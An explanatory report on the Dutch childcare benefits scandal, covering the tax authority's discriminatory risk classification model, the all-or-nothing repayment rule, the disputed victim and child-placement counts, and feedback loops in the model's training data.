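# Why Dutch institutions failed to notice and stop a harmful automated decision system

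## What happened in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal (*toeslagenaffaire*), the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters between 2005 and 2019. It stopped their childcare allowance and ordered many of them to repay everything they had received, often tens of thousands of euros, over errors as small as a missing signature. Some families lost their homes, marriages broke up, and courts placed some children in care. The Dutch cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

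The scandal is also a well-known case of harm involving a government algorithm. From April 2013, a self-learning risk classification model helped choose whose applications officials would check. The model never decided by itself who was entitled to money, and many parents came under suspicion in other ways. The harm came from an automated decision system in the broad sense, meaning the software, legal rules and staff that together produced decisions about people.

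### An allowance that parents receive first and account for later

The childcare allowance, introduced in 2005, refunds parents part of what they pay for childcare. The amount depends mainly on their income and the cost of the care. The Childcare Act created the right to the allowance, and the General Act on Means-Tested Benefits governs how the tax authority awards, pays and recovers it, along with three other benefits.

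A parent applies with an estimate of the year's income and childcare hours, receives advances based on it, and gets a final assessment afterwards. Suppose care costs €10,000 a year and the estimated income entitles the parent to a 90 percent refund, paid as €9,000 in advances. If a pay rise then lowers the entitlement to 80 percent, the parent must repay €1,000, although nobody has done anything wrong. Because the system routinely produces repayment demands, the unjust ones were easier to overlook. Tamara van Ark became responsible for childcare policy in October 2017. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the House of Representatives' report from the first of two parliamentary inquiries into the affair, says she noticed that many parents faced repayment demands, some of them high, and took this for a regular part of a system of advances.

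The allowance left more room for error than the other benefits, because it had many conditions and the amount depended on many variables. It was also largest for parents with the lowest incomes, so the people least able to repay tended to receive the highest repayment demands.

The 2005 reform also moved the risk of error onto parents. Until then, childcare organisations had been responsible for supplying the data, but the reform made parents responsible, according to *Erfenis van onrecht* (2025), a report on affected children in care by the independent Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen. Some parents left the paperwork to the childcare organisation or childminder but remained answerable for its contents.

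The law had no general hardship clause, a provision that would let the tax authority depart from the standard rules in extreme cases. The advisory department of the Council of State, which comments on bills before parliament votes on them, recommended a hardship clause in 2004, but the cabinet refused. According to the House of Representatives' first inquiry, the cabinet argued in effect that the authority had so many benefits to pay that it should work like a machine, and that exceptions would jam it. Members of parliament drafted an amendment to add a general hardship clause but never put it to a vote.

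The benefits system worked poorly. The cabinet wanted it in place quickly, chiefly because a new healthcare system depended on one of the other benefits, and neither ministers nor parliament paid much attention to whether the tax authority could run it. Until 2011 the authority had an inadequate IT system and could verify claims only after awarding the money, sometimes as much as five years later. Parents might then have to account for several years of childcare at once, long after spending the allowance on it. Late checks also made it easy for real fraudsters to collect the money and disappear.

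### Who made the policy, who paid and who judged

The Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment set the conditions for the allowance and the method of calculating it, and managed the budget. The Ministry of Finance carried out the policy through the Benefits department of the Tax and Customs Administration. A state secretary (a junior minister) at Finance answered to parliament for the tax authority. Finance was therefore responsible for sending the repayment demands, while Social Affairs owned the childcare rules and could propose changes to them.

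A parent who disagreed with a decision could object to Benefits and then go to court. The highest court for these disputes was the judicial division of the Council of State, whose advisory department had asked for the hardship clause. Parliament had passed the laws, and it supervised the ministers. The National Ombudsman, an independent office that investigates complaints about public bodies, could recommend a remedy but not impose one.

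### From the first payments to the second inquiry

- 2005 to 2008: Benefits concentrated on getting the payments out and on service to parents.
- 2009: The tax authority investigated several large childminding agencies on suspicion of fraud, among them De Appelbloesem. Such agencies offered parents "free" childcare, although the law required a contribution from the parents themselves. Benefits decided to reclaim the whole allowance from parents who had not paid their full contribution. This was the start of the all-or-nothing approach, and the Council of State let it stand in rulings from 2011 onwards.
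- October 2010: The first cabinet of prime minister Mark Rutte took office. Its coalition agreement promised a harder line on benefit fraud and also cut the tax authority's budget.
- 2011: A new IT system made it possible to check applications on a larger scale before payment.
- 2013: News media exposed the "Bulgarian fraud", in which a gang used fake addresses to collect housing and healthcare benefits. Childcare had no part in it, but political pressure on Benefits rose sharply. In April Benefits began to use the risk classification model. That summer the tax authority set up CAF, a team that investigated childcare providers and intermediaries whom it suspected of organising fraud.
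- 2014: In the case known as CAF 11, Benefits stopped the allowances of roughly 300 families because they were all clients of one childminding agency. It had not first assessed each family, and investigators had found no evidence of fraud at the agency.
- August 2017: The National Ombudsman published a critical report on CAF 11 and recommended compensation. Officials and ministers treated the case as an isolated one.
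- Autumn 2018: The newspaper *Trouw*, and later the broadcaster RTL Nieuws, began to publish extensively on what had happened to the parents.
- June 2019: State secretary Menno Snel established that the tax authority had wrongly treated the CAF 11 parents as potential fraudsters.
- October and November 2019: The Council of State abandoned its support for the all-or-nothing approach on 23 October. On 14 November an advisory committee under the former minister Piet Hein Donner concluded that the tax authority had acted with institutional bias in CAF 11. Benefits stopped using the risk classification model that month.
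- 17 December 2020: The first parliamentary inquiry published its report.
- 15 January 2021: The third Rutte cabinet resigned over the affair, two months before a scheduled election.
- 26 February 2024: The second parliamentary inquiry published its report.

The model can explain only part of the scandal, because it gave officials a new way to pick people for a process that was already severe. Benefits had been reclaiming whole allowances for about four years before the model scored its first application, and the highest court had supported this for part of that time. The practice of stopping the allowances of a provider's clients as a group also began before 2013.

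### How many people it harmed

Published counts of victims range from a few hundred families to more than 40,000 people, and they measure different things. The earliest discussion covered only the roughly 300 families of CAF 11. When the cabinet decided in 2020 to compensate victims more widely, it expected several thousand. The national statistics office, CBS, used a list of just over 24,000 recognised victims as of 1 April 2022, and many accounts still give about 26,000. By June 2026 the government had compensated 44,000 people, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026).

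The number of recognised victims grew partly because parents kept coming forward and partly because the definition is broad. It includes parents whom the tax authority treated as suspected fraudsters, as well as parents who had to repay everything over a small mistake because the rules were too harsh. Parents in the second group may never have been accused of fraud.

The largest dispute is over the test for recognising parents as victims. The government decided that Benefits had shown bias whenever it stopped an allowance without first sending a "stop letter", because the parent then had no chance to respond. It also accepted parents' word that no letter had come, because it assumed its own records of these letters were incomplete. According to NL Times, the newspaper NRC reported in June 2026 that at least 20,000 of the 44,000 recognised parents were not victims, and that senior officials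 and politicians had ignored internal warnings about this. Earlier that year, the government's audit service had confirmed that the letter records existed and were accurate.

NRC's estimate rests on seven closely involved sources and on internal emails and memos. Nobody has reassessed the individual files, and the ministry said it could not draw a well-founded conclusion about the number without doing so, though it did not explicitly deny the findings. A letter in the records shows only that a parent could respond, and the first inquiry found that Benefits handled objections slowly and not independently of the official who had made the original decision. Even if NRC's sources are right, up to 24,000 people remain, which is still "tens of thousands" of parents.

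The counts are also a poor measure of how hard the scandal hit each family. Benefits could label a parent malicious or grossly negligent, and that parent then had to repay the full debt in 24 equal monthly instalments, whatever the family's income. Parents who could not pay risked the seizure of their car or the forced sale of their home. The Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen retells the newspaper story of Janet, a divorced mother in The Hague who had to repay €40,000 in two years, or nearly €1,700 a month. She became depressed, her son went into care, and she had no contact with him for four months.

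### The children placed in care

The most recent CBS estimate that the Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen cites is that 2,090 children of affected parents were compulsorily placed in care between January 2015 and June 2022. That is 3.1 percent of the roughly 68,000 children CBS had on file. About 645 of those placed in care were still living away from home at the end of the period. CBS's first count, in October 2021, was 1,115. The count rose mainly because more parents had come forward as victims. News agency copy in Dagblad010's *Kinderen toeslagenouders willen onderzoek naar uithuisplaatsing* (2026) still used the figure of 2,090 that September.

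CBS counts a child when a court-ordered protection measure coincides with residential youth care. This misses placements before 2015 and formally voluntary ones, including cases where parents agreed because they expected a court order if they refused. The justice ministry's longer list of 3,532 children for whom a judge authorised a placement includes children who went to live with their other parent. It also lacks dates, so it doesn't show whether a placement came before or after the trouble with the tax authority.

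The figure of 2,090 is thus the number of children in care whose parents were victims, whether or not the scandal caused their placement. Research on whether it did is mixed. The justice inspectorate, Inspectie JenV (2023), reported that affected families were on average four times more likely to have a child under court-ordered supervision or guardianship. But these families also differed from the average family in other ways. In a November 2022 study for the inspectorate, CBS therefore matched them with similar unaffected families and found no evidence that the scandal had made child protection measures more frequent. Inspectie JenV noted that CBS later reworded three headings in its publications on the study but left the conclusions unchanged.

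Closer studies of individual families gave a different picture. The inspectorate looked at 20 families and found that the consequences of the scandal had contributed to a child protection measure in 17 of them, according to a cabinet letter to the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house. The Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen formally interviewed 35 children and 64 parents. It concluded that in almost all the families it spoke to, the scandal had done enough damage to lead eventually to a child being placed outside the home. The judiciary's own study of case files found that money problems were never the sole reason for intervening, Advocatie reported. That study covered only judges' decisions, and the chair of the Council for the Judiciary conceded that it gave a limited picture.

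These findings are compatible, because debt can contribute to the break-up of particular families without producing a difference that a statistical comparison of whole groups can detect. The interviews cannot show how often this happened among all affected families, because the people who spoke to the committee were not a random sample. The scandal probably contributed to some placements, but nobody knows how many. In December 2026 the children still did not know the exact grounds for their placements, according to EenVandaag's *Kinderen toeslagenaffaire willen onderzoek naar hun uithuisplaatsing* (2026).

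### The two parliamentary inquiries

Much of what the public knows about the decisions behind the scandal comes from two parliamentary inquiries. The House of Representatives set up the first in July 2020 to find out what ministers and top officials had known about the hard line on fraud, what they had done about it, and why it lasted so long. The committee studied documents and, over eleven days in November 2020, heard witnesses under oath. It concluded that the administration, the legislature and the courts had all breached basic principles of the rule of law.

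The committee's remit was narrow, partly because the House wanted a report before Christmas. It mainly examined the period from 2013 to November 2019, although it went back further for the origins of the all-or-nothing approach. Its task excluded lower-ranking officials, as well as parliament's own role except where that was prominent. Ministries also supplied documents slowly and sometimes incompletely. Several findings about what a minister did not know rest largely on that minister's own testimony, which was sworn but came from someone with a reputation to protect.

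The second inquiry examined how this could have happened, a question the first had left open. Parliament requested it in February 2021, according to the House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision*, and the committee began work a year later. It investigated fraud policy across social security and benefits, including parliament's own role, the sharing of personal data and the use of discriminatory risk profiles. After 40 public hearings, it published its report, *Blind voor mens en recht* (roughly "blind to people and law"; House of Representatives, 2024). The committee held all three branches of government responsible and warned that the underlying patterns persisted. Its report is the better source on causes across government because its scope is wider, but the first report gives more detail on who knew what about the childcare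 allowance.

The first report is of limited use for understanding the software because it describes the risk classification model in only a few paragraphs, and its remit excluded blacklists and risk profiles that included nationality. The Dutch data protection authority had separately investigated the use of nationality and found in 2020 that the model had involved improper and discriminatory processing.

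## How a risk score could lead to repayment of a whole year's benefits

Most of what the public knows about the risk classification model dates from the autumn of 2021, two years after Benefits stopped using it. In October, Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) accused the tax authority of racial profiling, and parliament asked the government to make the model public. State secretary Alexandra van Huffelen answered for the Ministry of Finance in two letters, the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021) of 26 November and its letter of the same title (2021) of 8 December. Both give the ministry's view of its own conduct, but Van Huffelen attached more than seventy internal documents to the first letter and admitted much that reflected badly on the ministry.

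### From draft decision to manual review

Once a month, Benefits' computer system recalculated each allowance from the latest data on income, childcare hours and household, and produced a draft decision for the year. Before paying, Benefits ran all draft decisions for childcare allowance and housing benefit through the model, which gave each a score between 0 and 1 estimating the risk that the application contained an error. According to the Ministerie van Financiën, the average score was 0.05, and more than 90 percent of applications scored below 0.2.

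The applications with the highest scores went to manual review, in which an official asked for documents and decided on entitlement. The number reviewed each month depended on how many reviewers were free. No fixed score marked an application as risky, so the same score could lead to a review one month but not the next. Benefits skipped applications in which nothing had changed, those it had recently checked and those already under objection, even if they had high scores, as the Ministerie van Financiën explained in the December letter.

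Selection affected parents' payments even before anyone opened the file. New applicants received no money until the review ended, which took a month and sometimes several, and the ministry conceded that this could put a family in financial difficulty. Parents who already had an allowance kept receiving the old amount, but Benefits held back any increase they had asked for. Amnesty International describes the immediate effect of selection as a suspension of payments, but this was true only for new applicants.

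The reviewers did not know an application's score or why it had been selected. They checked the application against the legal conditions, such as the parents' working hours, their own contribution to the costs and the registration of the childcare provider. Some asked for a few documents, while others asked for complete evidence over a long period. Because reviewers did not know what had raised the score, they had nothing particular to look for and could not tell the parent what seemed to be wrong. When Benefits began designing a successor in 2020, it planned for reviewers to know why an application had come to them and to tell the applicant.

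If a parent did not send the documents, or if Benefits failed to record them properly, the official cut the allowance even where the parent was entitled to it. Benefits also lost evidence. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), a government study of 600 childcare reviews that followed selection by the model, suggests that missing or incomplete replies were common. Officials wrote to the parent for information in 448 of the reviews and received no reply, or an incomplete one, in 221. They sent a reminder in only 71 of those 221 cases. The researchers had stratified the sample by outcome, so these proportions do not hold for all reviews, but the House of Representatives found that Benefits' management had decided in 2013 not to send reminders.

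### How the model arrived at a score

Benefits' own staff and data specialists built the model in 2013. They first listed indicators, which were facts about an application or applicant that they associated with errors from experience. For childcare, these included the type of care, the distance between home and childcare, income, existing benefit debts, whether the applicant had a partner, and the number and ages of the children. They then supplied the model with thousands of past applications that officials had reviewed and found correct or incorrect. The model used only the indicators that helped distinguish correct applications from incorrect ones.

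For the remaining indicators, the software calculated thresholds and weights. If errors were more common among parents who lived far from their childcare, for instance, the software might set a threshold at ten kilometres. The more sharply an indicator separated incorrect from correct applications, the more it added to the score. The parent's own contribution often weighed heavily, because officials had found more errors among parents who contributed little. Some values lowered the score because they were typical of correct applications.

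People chose the indicators, and the software calculated how much weight each one received. Staff regularly added new examples, many of them from reviews that the model had triggered, and the weights and thresholds could change from month to month. The model relied entirely on correlation, and nobody established beforehand whether an indicator had anything to do with the cause of an error.

It is also impossible to say how many points a single indicator added, because the model weighed them in combination. The Ministerie van Financiën gave the example of an address with two registered residents. They could be a single parent and a child, which is ordinary, or two adults without children, which is odd for a childcare claim, so the number of residents means little without the number of children. If staff removed one indicator, the weights of the others shifted too, so the change in the score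 did not measure that indicator's contribution. What happened after scoring also depended on everyone else's scores, since only the highest went to review.

This is a good reason to distrust any claim that nationality added a particular number of points to a parent's score. Benefits could still have found out which groups the model selected by comparing the selected applicants with everyone else, but it did not do so until November 2019, when the Donner committee requested it. In principle, an analyst could also rerun a preserved version of the model with one indicator changed and see who was no longer selected. But record-keeping was poor, and the ministry could no longer retrieve the indicator scores for 2014.

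### Whom the model selected

The fullest comparison is *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, which the ministry completed in April 2022. Between 2014 and 2019, officials carried out about 92,000 reviews of some 79,000 people whom the model had selected. About 66,000 reviews concerned housing benefit and about 26,000 the childcare allowance. Some 583,000 households receive the childcare allowance, so the model selected a very small group of them, with fewer than 400 reviews a month. Averages for 2015 to 2019 show that this group was unusual.

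| Childcare allowance | Selected for review | All recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Without Dutch nationality | 21% | 4% |
| Applicant's annual income | €14,948 | €38,485 |
| Has a partner | 23% | 86% |
| Number of children | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Monthly working hours needed to justify the childcare claimed | 147 | 57 |
| Distance from home to childcare | 1.4 km | 0.8 km |

These figures imply that the model selected recipients without Dutch nationality about six times as often as Dutch recipients, and single parents about twenty times as often as parents with a partner. Neither ratio measures the effect of nationality or of being single, because people tended to have several of the characteristics at once. The ministry concluded that a selected applicant would probably still have been in the highest-risk group if one of their characteristics had been different.

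In November 2019, Benefits checked the 1,000 highest childcare scores from one month of that year and found a similar pattern. About 82 percent of these applicants had a family income under €20,000, compared with 7 percent of the rest. Nearly 31 percent lived in one of the four largest cities, compared with 12.5 percent of the rest, although the model contained no indicator for place of residence.

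The ministry said the pattern arose partly because people with low incomes receive the largest allowances. That explanation is incomplete, because the ministry also said the score estimated the risk of an error, not the amount at stake. Van Huffelen did not rule out that the model was biased.

Two indicators related directly to foreign origin. One recorded whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and not being one raised the score. Benefits included it because of the Bulgarian fraud and because staff had found that applicants without Dutch nationality made more mistakes. Its effect weakened over the years as the examples included more correct applications from non-Dutch applicants, and Benefits removed it from the childcare model in October 2018. The other indicator measured how long ago the authorities had activated the applicant's citizen service number. According to internal documentation,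 its purpose was to establish how long someone had been in the Netherlands. The median was 2 years among selected childcare applicants and 28 years among all recipients. Removing the citizenship indicator could not have stopped migration from affecting the score while this second indicator was in use.

The Dutch data protection authority had examined only the use of nationality. In Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, its report of July 2020, it found three violations of privacy law:

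- Benefits kept records of the second nationalities of Dutch applicants, which it did not need for its work.
- It used nationality for an indicator in the risk classification model, although a less intrusive method was available.
- It used nationality to look for organised fraud, without being able to show that this was necessary.

The authority judged that using nationality in the model and in fraud searches was both unlawful and discriminatory. It tested whether the unequal treatment had an objective justification and found that the distinction was not reasonably proportionate to its purpose. The finding therefore did not depend on how many people lost money. The state secretary had endorsed the conclusions, as the Ministerie van Financiën noted in a letter of 7 December 2021. That month the authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million.

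### How a small error became a full repayment

Up to this point, a parent had lost time and perhaps some months of payments. The large repayments came from the all-or-nothing approach, which reviewers could apply until October 2019 if they found that a document was missing or that a small part of the parent's contribution was unpaid.

The law did not require repayment of the whole year's allowance. In 2009 Benefits asked the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, whether it could set the allowance at zero for parents who had paid no contribution. According to the House of Representatives, the State Advocate answered that Benefits could also award part of the allowance and should judge each case on its merits. The State Advocate called the strict reading no more than "arguable". Benefits chose it anyway because it regarded these parents as fraudsters, and later applied the same rule to administrative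 errors.

In an invented example, a parent has childcare costs of €13,000 in a year and receives an allowance of €12,000, leaving €1,000 to pay. The parent pays €900 but not the remaining €100.

- Under proportionate recovery, Benefits counts only the €12,900 that the parent actually paid the provider. The allowance covers twelve-thirteenths of the costs, so the parent is entitled to about €11,908 and repays about €92.
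- Under the all-or-nothing approach, the entitlement is zero. The parent repays €12,000, although the money has already gone to the childcare provider.

The second amount is 130 times the first. Spread over 24 months, it comes to €500 a month, or about 40 percent of the average income of the childcare applicants the model selected.

A parent who could not afford the standard instalments could ask for a personal payment plan, with monthly amounts based on ability to pay. If the request was granted, the payments ended after two years, even if part of the debt remained. The tax authority could still deduct the rest from benefits and tax refunds for another three years. If the parent in the example could spare €50 a month, the payments would total €1,200 instead of €12,000.

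Parents with the malice or gross negligence label could not get such a plan, so they still faced the 24 full instalments and the risk of seizure. The tax authority generally had no date after which it stopped trying to collect the debt. Debt counsellors could turn labelled parents away, and in some cases the tax authority refused to take part in a voluntary settlement between parents and their creditors. The Ministerie van Financiën acknowledged that people could fall below the subsistence minimum as a result.

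Between 2012 and 2019, officials applied the label to some 25,000 to 35,000 people. A later re-check of a sample suggested that most of these decisions lacked adequate grounds. According to internal memos from late 2019, about two-thirds of requests for a personal plan had failed because of the label. Often no second official had looked at the refusal. A common reason for refusal was that the parent had been late in reporting that the childcare had ended, which is weak evidence of malice.

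The size of the debt could itself count against a parent. To clear a backlog of 7,000 requests, a memo of February 2016 proposed labelling everyone who owed more than €3,000 in childcare allowance, without any verification. Amnesty International presents this as standing practice, but its source, the parliamentary inquiry, reported that nobody knew what had become of the proposal. The ministry has since admitted, however, that officials often gave the label too quickly when a debt exceeded a certain amount, so some version of the practice did exist. It made the all-or-nothing approach worse, because parents could look like fraudsters on account of a debt that Benefits' own rule had inflated. A debt of €92 would never have reached such a threshold, but the strict rule turned the same mistake into a debt of €12,000.

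### Routes that bypassed the model

All of this could also happen to parents the model had never selected. Benefits ran a separate check called "high allowance, high risk", which picked out childcare applications above a fixed annual amount and needed no self-learning software. It also ran thematic checks, for example on whether people had updated their allowance after moving in with a partner.

CAF cases began with a suspected childcare provider. When CAF reported its suspicions, officials at Benefits could query a database for the provider's clients. Until mid-2016, they often set a date on which the whole group's allowance would stop, and each parent had to submit many documents before then to prove entitlement. Staff called this approach "80/20", on the assumption that 80 percent of the clients were bad and 20 percent good. According to the House of Representatives, no data supported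 those percentages.

The CAF 11 case shows that the process hardly needed a risk score. The case started from two reports by a municipal health service in 2011, two years before the model existed. Investigators visited sixteen childminders in late 2013. In April 2014, Benefits' enforcement managers decided to stop the allowances of all the childminding agency's clients, more than a month before investigators visited the agency.

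Officials also searched by nationality without the model, using an ordinary database query. According to Amnesty International, which draws on the data protection authority's report, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality after a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people of that nationality. This was the third violation the authority identified.

The last route was through FSV, the tax authority's register of fraud signals. An official in Benefits chose by hand which reports of possible benefit fraud to register. Staff also put about half of the people in FSV on a "supervision list", and the ministry could not explain why they had listed some people and not others. For a long period, officials manually reviewed every new application or change from anyone on that list. Each review gave an official another chance to find a small error and reclaim the year's allowance.

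The FSV register covered taxes as well as benefits. It held the names of 270,000 people, and the data protection authority fined the tax administration €3.7 million for it (Associated Press, *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list*, 2022). Only some of the affected childcare parents were on it (DutchNews, 2022), so the 270,000 is not a count of the scandal's victims. The register had no legal basis and many entries were wrong, according to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’*. An internal investigation also found that staff had been instructed to use people's nationality and appearance in judging whether they were a fraud risk (WTOP, *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list*, 2022).

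In 2013, the model's developers used cases from the predecessor of the FSV register as training examples, so suspicions that officials had recorded by hand helped shape the first scores. FSV itself had no automatic connection to other systems, and selection by the model did not usually lead to an entry in it.

### Whether an algorithm caused the scandal

Accounts from outside the Netherlands often focus on the software. Aleid Wolfsen, who chaired the data protection authority, encouraged this when he announced the 2021 fine. *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*, a notice from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes him as saying that "unlawful processing with an algorithm" had violated the right to non-discrimination. That is correct about the model's use of nationality, but it does not show that the algorithm took the parents' money.

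Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* is more careful than its title suggests. It calls the model a small but important aspect of the scandal and does not attribute all the harm to the discrimination it describes. Its main charge, that the model scored people on nationality, is correct. The government had told Amnesty that asking whether someone was a Dutch citizen did not make nationality a risk factor. Amnesty replied that scoring people on Dutch citizenship is scoring them on nationality, and the data protection authority had already reached the same conclusion. Amnesty was also right that neither reviewers nor parents could find out why the model had selected an application.

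Its description of the model as fraud detection is harder to judge. The score estimated the risk of an error, which need not be fraud. But the government presented the model in 2013 as one of its measures against fraud, and the second parliamentary inquiry found that Benefits confused the risk of error with the risk of fraud in practice.

In the risk model, a second nationality made no difference. A parent with Dutch and Turkish nationality received the same value on the citizenship indicator as a parent with only Dutch nationality, while parents without Dutch nationality scored worse. Several press accounts got this form of discrimination wrong. NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) says that the registration of a second nationality affected parents' chances of getting an allowance, and DutchNews' *Tax office fined €2.7m for discriminating against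 dual national families* (2021) also focuses on dual nationals. The press was right that officials used second nationalities, though. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens noted that government auditors had found staff requesting them in CAF cases.

The ministry argued in its defence that officials always decided on entitlement and that CAF did not use the model. The first claim is true, but it did not make the officials much of a safeguard. They did not know why a file had been selected, so they could not judge whether the selection was sensible. They could choose which documents to demand, but once they found an error, the strict rule left them little to decide.

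The Ministerie van Financiën's claim that CAF cases made no use of the model was too simple. Four months after the ministry made it, its own *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* disclosed that Benefits had added risk scores to the files of a screening team. That team assessed signals of misuse, helped open CAF investigations, and could pass the information on to the people working on them. The accountancy firm PwC concluded in 2023 that this wider use of the scores had not directly led Benefits to cut or stop allowances. The model therefore probably did not cost CAF parents their money, but the ministry was wrong to suggest that it had nothing to do with their cases.

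The best evidence on how many of the scandal's victims the model selected comes from *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling*. The model selected more than 80,000 people, of whom about 5,500 were also recognised victims, according to a count published in January 2024. Those 5,500 are about 7 percent of the people selected and one in eight of the 44,000 compensated parents. Even if all of them were among the roughly 24,000 parents whose status NRC's sources did not dispute, they would make up less than a quarter of that group.

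These shares are rough. More of the selected people may have been recognised as victims since the count, and some who suffered never applied for recognition. A parent on both lists may also have lost the allowance in a CAF case or in a year when the model did not select them, so the overlap does not show that the model's selection caused the harm. Only a large error in the figures would change the main result, that most recognised victims did not get into trouble through the model. The model also selected many people outside the childcare scandal. Of the roughly 20,000 selected people without Dutch nationality, about 17,000 had applied for housing benefit and only about 4,000 for childcare allowance, including some who had applied for both.

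The same study tested whether officials treated the model's selections more harshly than others. For childcare, it compared them with 600 applications from the high-allowance check and found no sign of harsher treatment. Officials sent reminders more often to parents the model had selected, and across both benefits they telephoned applicants or third parties somewhat more often. The only unfavourable difference was that reviewers more often marked the model's selections for special treatment in future, though this seldom led to anything.

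The result has limits. Benefits' own staff coded the files, although two outside professors checked the design and outcomes. The staff recorded only the procedure, not whether each decision had been right. The comparison group had gone through the same severe process, so equal treatment means that both groups faced the same rules, not that either had a fair review.

Officials reduced or stopped the allowance in 60 to 70 percent of the applications the model selected. For childcare, they recovered an average of 45 percent of the allowance, so losing the whole amount was a real danger but not the usual result.

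If Benefits had never built the model, the same officials would have reviewed other applications under the same rule, and some of those parents would have had to repay everything. But a random selection would have included far fewer single parents and far fewer people without Dutch nationality. It would probably also have turned up fewer errors, so the model may have added to the total harm as well as changing who suffered it. Benefits meant to find mistakes early, before parents had built up large debts, and with proportionate recovery that would often have helped them. Under the all-or-nothing approach, a model that was good at finding small mistakes led officials to the parents whose punishment would be most disproportionate.

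## Why the agency's own data did not reveal the errors

The agency's records made the risk classification model look successful. PwC's *Onderzoek gebruik risicoscores van het risicoclassificatiemodel* (2023), a study for the government, reports that the model put forward 92,882 applications for manual review between 2014 and 2019. Officials lowered or stopped the payment in 61,591 of them (66 percent) and raised it in only 5,929. PwC concluded that Benefits had been able to spare more than 60,000 people from having to repay money later, although the figure counts applications and some people were reviewed more than once. The cabinet had resigned more than two years before the study over the harm that such corrections had done.

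### What counted as an error

The Ministerie van Financiën explained in December 2021 that, under the all-or-nothing approach, one small flaw was enough for reviewers to treat a whole application as unjustified. The statistics therefore did not distinguish between a parent who was €100 short and one who had invented the childcare. The hit rate, meaning the share of selected applications that officials corrected downwards, measured how often they found a flaw, not how many parents had cheated.

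Many of the recorded errors were missing papers. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* includes 100 childcare files in which officials stopped the allowance after the model had selected the application. Officials wrote to 92 of these parents for information, and 88 of them sent no reply or an incomplete one. Six of the 88 were sent a reminder. In 100 other files, where the allowance stayed the same, officials wrote to 43 parents, and five sent no reply or an incomplete one.

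The law required Benefits to send a reminder and wait for the new deadline to pass before it stopped an allowance, but in some work processes it sent the reminder and stopped the money at the same time. Some applications were therefore probably classed as "incorrect" because of how Benefits had handled them, although some of the parents who did not reply may have had no right to the money. A notice about the study in the Staatscourant (2024), the government gazette, acknowledged that the stops were based on the legislation and policy choices of the time.

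The strict rule also made small errors look large. Ministerie van Financiën's *Gegevensbeschermingseffectbeoordeling* (2021), an internal data protection assessment of the model, explains that staff turned past reviews into training examples, labelling each one correct or incorrect by how much the review had changed the allowance. An unpaid €100 that should have cost a parent about €92 could produce a difference of €12,000, so these labels could not separate small mistakes from large ones.

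The malice or gross negligence label was supposed to record intent, but officials sometimes based it on the size of the debt, so it was not always reliable evidence of fraud. Among applications the model had selected, 12 percent of the childcare cases later received the label (3,085 of 26,054), compared with less than 1 percent of the housing benefit cases (612 of 66,828). This difference does not necessarily mean that childcare parents were more dishonest, because childcare debts tended to be larger.

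A later random check found that 94 percent of these labels were unjustified under present criteria. Because the cases were drawn at random, the check is better evidence about the labels in general than complaints would be. The criteria had changed in the meantime, so the check does not show that officials broke their instructions in 94 percent of cases. Still, anyone who measured fraud by counting these labels would have counted mostly parents whom nobody had shown to be dishonest.

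### Learning from people already under suspicion

Benefits fed the results of manual reviews back into the model as examples. This created a feedback loop, a process whose output becomes part of its later input. It also created a problem known as selective labels, because Benefits knew the outcomes only for applications it had reviewed, and it had not chosen most of those at random.

Suppose two groups of parents each submit 1,000 applications, 100 of them incorrect. Officials check a random 5 percent of the first group's applications and a random 50 percent of the second's, and they find every error in the files they check. They will record about 5 errors in the first group and 50 in the second. The second total is higher only because officials checked ten times as many applications, but someone who sees only the totals will think the second group makes ten times as many mistakes.

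Whether a model makes the same mistake depends on how staff treat the applications that nobody reviewed. If staff count them as correct, the error rates in the examples are 0.5 percent and 5 percent, and the model learns a difference that does not exist. If staff leave them out, the rate is 10 percent in both groups (5 in 50 and 50 in 500), and the model learns no difference.

The data protection assessment suggests that Benefits mostly left them out. It lists five sources of training examples.

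| Source | Applications it supplied | Possible label |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-collected file | Cases gathered from May 2013 onwards | Correct or incorrect |
| Review records | Applications that officials had checked | Correct or incorrect |
| Green Lane | Low-risk applications that officials had approved in a pilot | Correct only |
| Intensive supervision teams | Cases that the teams regarded as deliberate violations | Incorrect only |
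| DTCheck | Applications that nobody had reviewed, for 2017 only | Correct only |

For DTCheck, staff compared the provisional allowance with the final one and looked at the changes applicants had reported. They then drew a stratified sample from the applications that seemed correct. This was more careful than treating every unreviewed application as correct, and it covered a single benefit year. Unequal checking therefore probably did not distort the model in the simple way the first calculation describes.

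One-sided sources could still distort the apparent error rates. Suppose two groups make mistakes equally often, with 5 errors in 50 examples from the first group and 50 in 500 from the second. Staff then add 50 correct examples from the first group, through something like Green Lane, and 50 incorrect ones from the second, through the supervision teams. The first group now has 5 errors in 100 examples and the second has 100 in 550, so their apparent error rates are 5 percent and about 18 percent. The real effect may have been much weaker, because the supervision teams supplied relatively few cases. The hand-collected file made up a substantial part of the examples, but its quality varied and staff had not always recorded where the cases came from.

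Conclusions from the repeated reviews of people on the supervision list also became training examples for as long as the model was in use. *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems*, a 2025 safety analysis by Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe, calls this a runaway feedback loop, which amplifies its own effects. People stayed on the list for 4.8 years on average, long enough for even a baseless suspicion to produce "incorrect" examples.

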